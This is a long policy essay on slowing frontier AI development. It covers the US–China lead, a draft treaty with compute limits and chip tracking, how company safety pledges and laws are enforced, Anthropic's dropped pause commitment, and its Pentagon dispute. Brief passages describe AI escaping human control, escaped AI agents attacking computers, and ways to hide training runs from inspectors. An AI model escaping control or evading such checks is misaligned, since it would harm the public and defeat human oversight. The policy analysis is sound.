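Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Kimi K3's strong results in July suggest that the gap may since have narrowed, but comparisons of public models leave out whatever each side has not released. On Epoch's range, democracies could gain four to fourteen months. Because a government could easily misjudge the gap, a cautious one would want to keep some of that time in reserve, which would make the gain smaller.

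### Whether second place would be a disaster

All this matters only if falling behind China would be intolerable. Bessent assumes it would be, and Amodei's rule depends on a similar assumption. Stefan Bauschard, a debate coach who writes about AI, disputes that a Chinese lead would be decisive. If he is right, democracies could slow down by more than their lead and accept being behind for a time.

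Good reasons support that view. American companies have led in AI for years without giving the United States control over China. A country becomes richer or militarily stronger by putting AI to use in its factories, laboratories and armed forces, which takes much longer than a few months. Both countries' nuclear weapons deter an attack regardless of which country has the better model.

But some discoveries favour whoever makes them first. AI companies have recently found weaknesses in cryptography, which the White House said "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A government that secretly found a worse weakness could read its rivals' communications until they changed their systems. And if recursive self-improvement became rapid, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

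Many supporters of pacing want a slowdown because they fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI might transform the world in months. A small lead would matter most in that case, so they can't easily claim that it wouldn't matter much who was ahead. One possible answer is that whoever built superintelligence first would lose control of it anyway. China would then have nothing to gain by being first, and its government would have the same reason to slow down as everyone else, provided that it believed this too.

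### What governments have said and done

China's official position is more cooperative than Bessent's remarks suggest. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for AI to stay under human control and objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. China did not offer to slow frontier development in either proposal, and in both it strongly emphasised giving poorer countries access to the technology.

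The objection to exclusive groups is a problem for Amodei, who wants to work with China on safety while denying it chips. China would probably ask for looser export controls in return for slowing down. If the United States agreed and the deal later collapsed, American companies would have a smaller lead than they had before the deal.

The United States has shown little interest in global rules. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. The United States and China have since found some common ground, but it leads away from a slowdown. In 2026 the G20 countries, including China and Russia, unanimously endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework that favours light regulation and advises governments not to create new AI regulators.

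A more practical step between the two governments is a hotline for AI incidents. If escaped AI agents attacked Chinese computers from American ones, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack by the United States, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. A hotline would not slow development or check who is slowing, but it can precede a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later, though they had been negotiating over tests for years.

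The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026. Altman has addressed the council, about three months after he and Pachocki asked for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. The council can impose duties on every UN member, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions, so it could enforce only a slowdown that all five had already accepted.

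On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He can't require them to, but the framework could build on the international scientific panel on AI and the regular dialogue between governments that the General Assembly created in 2025. A year would be very fast for a treaty, since governments took about three years to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is also longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI, so companies that slowed down to wait for the framework could lose that lead before it was ready.

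### Designs for a longer delay

The AI Futures Project has a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive at the start of 2030, the delay would last ten years, 15 times as long as an 8-month lead could allow. Companies would have to spread three years of progress over 13 years, moving at less than a quarter of full speed. A slowdown on that scale is impossible without China's cooperation, which is why Lifland, who works at the project, wants an early American pause to lead to negotiations.

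An agreement of that length would also have to last through at least three American presidential elections and several shifts in opinion about how dangerous AI is. The Biden executive order was revoked after the next election. A target year helps companies and governments plan, but researchers might solve alignment well before 2040 or still be working on it then.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the full text of a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it was possible to do so safely. The ban would have no fixed end date and would be much stricter than anything Amodei has proposed.

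The draft treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations. This limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and it would rule out models far smaller than today's frontier models. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. People could keep using existing AI products.

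#### Checking compliance

Anthropic objected in June that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The draft treaty deals with this by tracking chips, which are physical objects and come from very few places. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest ones. Governments would record where the chips go, move large groups of them into declared facilities and let inspectors verify how their owners use them.

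The rules would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model that went on sale in 2022. A threshold this strict would make cheating with one small hidden cluster too slow to be useful. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Twenty such clusters working together could do it in three months, although linking distant clusters would waste some of their power.

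Inspectors would find some AI chips very hard to track. Companies and governments have already bought millions of them, and they would have to account for those as well as for new ones. China is also building up its own chip industry, so inspectors would have to check Chinese factories as well as track TSMC's output.

Better training methods are an even harder problem. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train could be trained within the limit in just over two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. But a few people can do such research with pens and whiteboards, and a chip register would not reveal it. Governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spying. These methods are unreliable, and they could damage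 ordinary computer science if inspectors misjudged which research the ban covers.

The researchers admit that their treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist, but they think racing to superintelligence would be worse. Someone who disagrees could still use much of the design. The same chip records and inspections would work with a limit well above 10²⁴ that rose by an agreed amount each year. This would replace the ban with an agreed pace that China and the United States could both check. Locating the chips and training the inspectors would take years for either version, so governments that might want a slowdown later would have to start that work before they had agreed to one.

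## Enforceability and accountability compared

A treaty with chip records and inspectors would be far easier to enforce than anything that restrains AI companies today. The current restraints are the companies' own pledges, promises that officials have arranged, and laws that mostly require disclosure. The table compares an example of each with the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require.

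| | Company pledge: Anthropic's 14-day wait | Government-arranged promise: White House Accord | Law in force: California's SB 53 | Proposed law: Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Anthropic | The White House and six companies, with the details left to each company | The legislature, but each company writes its own safety framework | Congress, with an agency able to lengthen the wait |
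| Who checks it | Anthropic's staff, and perhaps METR's team | An auditor that the company hires | The attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Evaluators inside the company, and a government agency or licensed testers |
| What a breach costs | Reputation | Reputation and officials' goodwill | Up to $1 million per violation | Not specified |
| Who can change it | Anthropic, at any time | The signatories, and a new administration could ignore it | The legislature, though a company can change its own framework if it publishes its reasons | Congress |
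| To whom the decision-maker answers | Anthropic's board, and the trust that elects most of it | Independent directors and, informally, the White House | The courts, in cases brought by an attorney general whom voters elect | The courts, Congress and voters |

SB 53 is closer to a pledge than the table may suggest, because the company still chooses what its framework promises.

### A breach on day 5

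Suppose a company has promised to wait 14 days before using a new model for capability research, and one of its teams starts on day 5. The team gets up to ten days of forbidden use. If the older model is 80% as productive as the new one, the breach gains the company up to two days' worth of research. That isn't much, but the company could repeat this with every new model.

If the wait is only a voluntary pledge, probably nobody outside the company will find out that it was broken. An embedded evaluator might notice the team's work in the company's records and describe it in a report, which the company could perhaps redact before publication. The company would then have to explain the breach to customers, recruits and journalists. It could avoid this by announcing on day 4 that it had shortened the wait to four days. Amodei has presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company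 could do so without breaking its word.

The White House Accord would add little, because it contains no waiting period. If the company had listed the wait among its internal controls, its auditor should find the failure and report it to the independent directors. The directors could discipline whoever was responsible, but the company would owe no penalty and the public might never hear about the failure.

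Under SB 53, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the early use itself if the company had included the wait in its official framework, but the early use would be legal if the promise appeared only in an essay by the chief executive. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could therefore break the law by assuring the public on day 10 that it was observing the wait. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations, so the attorney general might learn the truth without having any inspectors.

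The fine would be negligible for a company the size of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue, or about 80 minutes if a court counted each of the ten days as a separate violation.

Amodei has not said what the penalty should be for breaking his proposed law. If Congress copied California's fine, breaking the law would be just as cheap. Congress could instead let an agency order the team to stop and the company to start the wait again. A new 14-day wait would lose the company 2.8 days' worth of research, compared with the two days it gained by cheating. That would deter a company only if it thought its chance of getting caught was more than about seven in ten. If the chance were one in five, the penalty would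 have to be more than five times the gain. Evaluators inside the company would make cheating more likely to be discovered, so any given penalty would be a better deterrent.

### How a pledge can become partly enforceable

Three kinds of law can already turn some company promises into duties, though none of them was designed to slow AI down.

#### The company's own framework

Companies can keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework that SB 53 makes binding by putting them in another document. Anthropic does something like this. It calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it manages catastrophic risks, a voluntary framework. Williams and Freund, of the research group GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. A reader therefore can't assume that the attorney general can enforce a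 promise in the scaling policy.

Keeping the documents apart is normal, since any company would be careful about what it wrote in a document that could lead to a penalty. A legislature could extend the duty to every safety commitment a company makes in public, wherever it appears, but companies would then probably make fewer of them.

#### Consumer protection

The FTC can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan as saying that the commission could be much more aggressive in holding the AI industry liable for harm. A broken waiting period would be a hard case for the commission, because most subscribers choose a chatbot for its quality and price, and few would cancel because researchers had used a new model ten days early. The commission would have a better case if the company had used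 the promise to win contracts from cautious businesses.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company later violates it. The process is slow, but the penalties can be very large. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated a 2012 privacy order.

California's consumer law may reach further. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so false ones could be illegal advertising. Nike later settled for $1.5 million. An AI company's account of how carefully it trains its models is a similar statement. But since 2004, private plaintiffs under these laws have had to show that they lost money or property. A citizen who had lost neither would have to persuade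 the attorney general to sue.

#### Securities law

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so it can now also be held liable for misleading investors. Shareholders can sue if they lose money because the company made a false statement about something important. If the false statement was in the registration statement, they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Regulators have brought cases over safety claims before. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX.

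Courts often dismiss vague claims, such as a commitment to integrity, because no sensible investor would rely on them. "We wait 14 days" is specific enough to be false. Securities law is still a poor fit for the early use on day 5, because shareholders can recover only losses, and the share price might rise if that use helped the next model arrive sooner. Investors would have a claim only if the truth came out and the price fell. The company could also warn them in advance that it might shorten the wait at any time.

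Securities disclosure rules protect investors, but if AI escaped human control, most of the victims would never have owned a share. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and he thinks AI needs a second prospectus.

Anthropic's prospectus also contained few promises about speed. As Mowshowitz read it, the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but wanted any other pacing measures to apply to the whole industry. He found that its core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if that plan failed. An investor who had read the prospectus could hardly claim that Anthropic had promised to go slowly. A month later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and delayed a training run, going somewhat further on its own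 than the prospectus had led Mowshowitz to expect.

#### Who can overrule the company's leaders

Listing also made Anthropic describe its unusual governance. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated public benefit, the responsible development of AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the directors. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

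The duty to consider the public is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth. People the company might harm have no such right. The trust is even harder to enforce, because only very large investors could afford the stake required to sue. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that outside shareholders must hold 10% of certain votes for a year before suing and keep that share throughout the case.

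In practice, Anthropic's leaders answer mostly to people inside the company. Sharma notes that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether risk assessments are good enough. The board and the trust must also approve if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This requirement is a useful check on the excuse companies are most likely to make. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

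Sharma would ask any AI company who has the authority to pause, whether it has the money to survive a 90-day delay, and what happens to managers who ignore the rules. Anthropic can probably afford the delay, since Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand, though it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. What happens to managers is harder to judge, because companies seldom tell outsiders how they discipline executives.

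Outside investors can still raise concerns. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its share offering until it had addressed concerns about governance, safety and pace, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. He could not compel the company to pause, and the offering went ahead.

### How earlier promises fared

#### The White House commitments of 2023

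In 2024 Apple joined the 15 companies that had made commitments to the Biden White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that each of the 16 had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting threats from insiders, and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

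The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. The companies most relevant to a slowdown therefore scored above average.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some of the signatories hardly develop models. The researchers also couldn't establish what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

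The low scores are therefore better evidence of badly designed promises than of bad faith. More than a year after the companies signed, a careful outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to each company and publicly verifiable. Anthropic's 14-day wait is at least precise. The White House Accord has deadlines and auditors, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but it seems to let each company write the standards its auditor will apply.

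#### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Each company that signed at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework. Williams and Freund count 12 companies that now have one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the summit, so the Seoul commitments prompted nine at most. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored 12 frameworks between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. Those scores measure the quality of the plans, not whether the companies follow them, which is much harder to test from outside.

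Signing has not guaranteed good practice. The Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to two signatories, xAI and Mistral, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so companies may not see it as neutral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose customers can add their own controls.

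The index also records that companies reversed an older kind of pledge. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually changed their positions and sought defence work. No law had required the bans, so the companies could drop them without anyone's permission.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most important Seoul commitment was the promise to stop, and Anthropic had made a similar one in 2023. According to the text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, its policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if those models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise.

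Anthropic (2026) explained its decision the same day, saying in part that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high. It supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished it had more powerful models.

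Anthropic also found that governments had moved slowly and that it couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone. For example, RAND, a research institute, had judged it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers. An executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

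Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. That is a persuasive criticism of the old policy, but it applies to every rule that a company administers itself. A company that has to wait after training a model that "advances the frontier" has the same incentive to decide that its latest model doesn't. Having somebody outside the company decide would reduce the problem. Anthropic instead removed the consequence by dropping the pause.

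In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match any better ones that a competitor adopts at a similar cost. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that a company won't keep. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies.

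It is hard to say whether Anthropic broke its word. A footnote in the second version of the policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. By that reading, Anthropic had reserved the right to do roughly what it did. But many people believed the promise was firm, and they could hardly be expected to plan around an exception in a footnote. Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing such promises from any AI company.

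The old policy did change the company's behaviour while it lasted. To comply with it, Anthropic developed better programs for blocking help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated a full set of these safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic itself noted that this was manageable. A pause could have lost the company its place at the frontier, and Anthropic dropped that commitment before it had to act on it.

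Nine months later, in November, Anthropic said it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The old policy called for a pause if Anthropic's safeguards for that level were inadequate. The new one commits the company only to pursue the relevant goals on its list. Anthropic delayed a training run that month, but its policy did not require it to.

Policies like this also change often. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes fast, and a new version can be stricter than the last. But a rival that had slowed down because of one version would need to check each later version to see whether the commitments had changed.

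### Whether companies can restrain themselves

Karpf argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction makes money, and that regulation can change that direction by rewarding some uses and punishing others. He credits Amodei, though not Altman or Musk, with good intentions, but he thinks commercial pressure warps such intentions "in utterly predictable ways".

This argument is about incentives, so evidence that a leader is sincere doesn't refute it. Karpf's view implies that companies will keep easy promises and revise difficult ones, and Anthropic's experience with its scaling policy fits that well. But Anthropic is only one company, and few AI companies have made a promise difficult enough to test the prediction.

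#### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on the company's reputation. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The center announced its signature in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

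The signatories are an unusual mixture, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe and the economist Oliver Hart. Nate Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence, signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who became known online for wanting faster AI development. Some have businesses in the AI industry, among them Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

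The charge of racing is largely fair. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic's business plan depends on automating AI research before its rivals do. Amodei defends this by arguing that somebody will build the technology and that a careful company at the front can influence the others. Mowshowitz accepts that this has had good effects, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and notes that its success encourages others to race.

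The signatories are less convincing when they say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its safety pledges, because the company explained the biggest change in a long public post. They also criticise Anthropic more than companies that have promised less because, they say, it alone presents itself as a safety company and profits from that reputation. That is a reasonable complaint about marketing. But if companies learn that making safety promises attracts more criticism than making none, some will stop making them.

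The statement doesn't propose a law or a regulator, and its signatories probably couldn't have agreed on one. It may lead people to trust Anthropic's pledges less, but it offers no other way to restrain the company.

#### Regulatory capture

The signatories also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a suspicion that Sacks, Hanley and Rao share. The idea that companies seek regulation for their own benefit goes back at least to the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulation.

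The text of a proposal is better evidence of a company's motives than its enthusiasm for regulation, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both say they wanted rules. The most revealing provisions cover who chooses the inspectors and whether complying with the law protects a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's leaked draft bill did badly on the first point, since evaluators could have certified themselves. Amodei's principles six weeks later did well on both. The accusation therefore has to be checked against each proposal and against what the company's lobbyists ask for in private.

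Fear of regulatory capture is also a poor reason to prefer voluntary promises. A company that writes its own rule, judges its own compliance and can cancel the rule at will already has the control it would gain by capturing a regulator.

#### What the companies can say in reply

Companies can act sooner than legislatures. On 12 September, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and METR's team had access by 15 October. Congress passed none of its pending AI bills in that time. But a company can withdraw a promise as quickly as it made it, while a legislature's slowness also protects good laws from hasty repeal.

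Companies also know more about their models than governments do. If Anthropic's own scientists couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a biological threshold, officials with less access would probably do worse. That is a good reason to let officials see the evidence. METR's small team formed its own view of Anthropic's research once it had access, so the company's greater knowledge is a much weaker reason to let it decide alone.

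The companies' third reply is that they have asked for laws themselves. Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures, which the company hopes "to formalize over time", as first steps towards the law he wants. If Congress passes a waiting period, Anthropic's own will have served as a useful trial. Until then, asking for a law doesn't bind the company to anything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

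Governments can also fail these tests. They can be slow, industries can capture them, and officials can use their powers arbitrarily. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is mainly an example of arbitrary use of power, and it began when the company tried to keep a restriction that the government wanted it to drop.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot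 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The government had a serious argument. An army doesn't want to discover in a crisis that a supplier objects to an operation, and officials regarded Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. But the Pentagon could have addressed much of that concern by buying from another supplier. Instead, it also barred its contractors from using Claude in their work on Pentagon systems.

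On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. But in August, a federal court in California had concluded that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

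On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American businesses could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

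Officials can act quickly when they want to. Hegseth made a formal determination a week after meeting Amodei. The courts took much longer to review it. The 180-day period for removing Claude ended on 2 September, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent most of the disruption.

Even so, the Pentagon had to defend its decision before judges, who published an opinion and a dissent. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired military officers filed arguments on Anthropic's side. Anthropic faced no such process when it dropped its promise to pause, and people who objected to version 3.0 of its scaling policy could only criticize it publicly.

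The dispute also complicates Karpf's argument. Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February, the same day that Hegseth met Amodei. That week, the company gave up one restriction because it might cost too much and kept two others at the risk of losing all its Pentagon work. Refusing may have won it some customers and recruits, but the promise was still expensive to keep. The restrictions it kept were terms in a signed contract and required nothing of its rivals. A pause was different because the company thought it would be pointless if its rivals carried on.

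The most troubling problem for a law on the pace of AI development is that the government might regulate AI while also being a customer that wants powerful AI with few conditions. An agency that doesn't buy AI should therefore decide whether to delay a model. It would need to give the company notice and reasons, and the company would need access to a court that could rule within days.

A fixed waiting period would also be harder to abuse than a general power to block models that officials consider unacceptable, because anyone can check whether 60 days have passed. Officials would still decide which models have to wait, and they might delay more models from a company they disliked.
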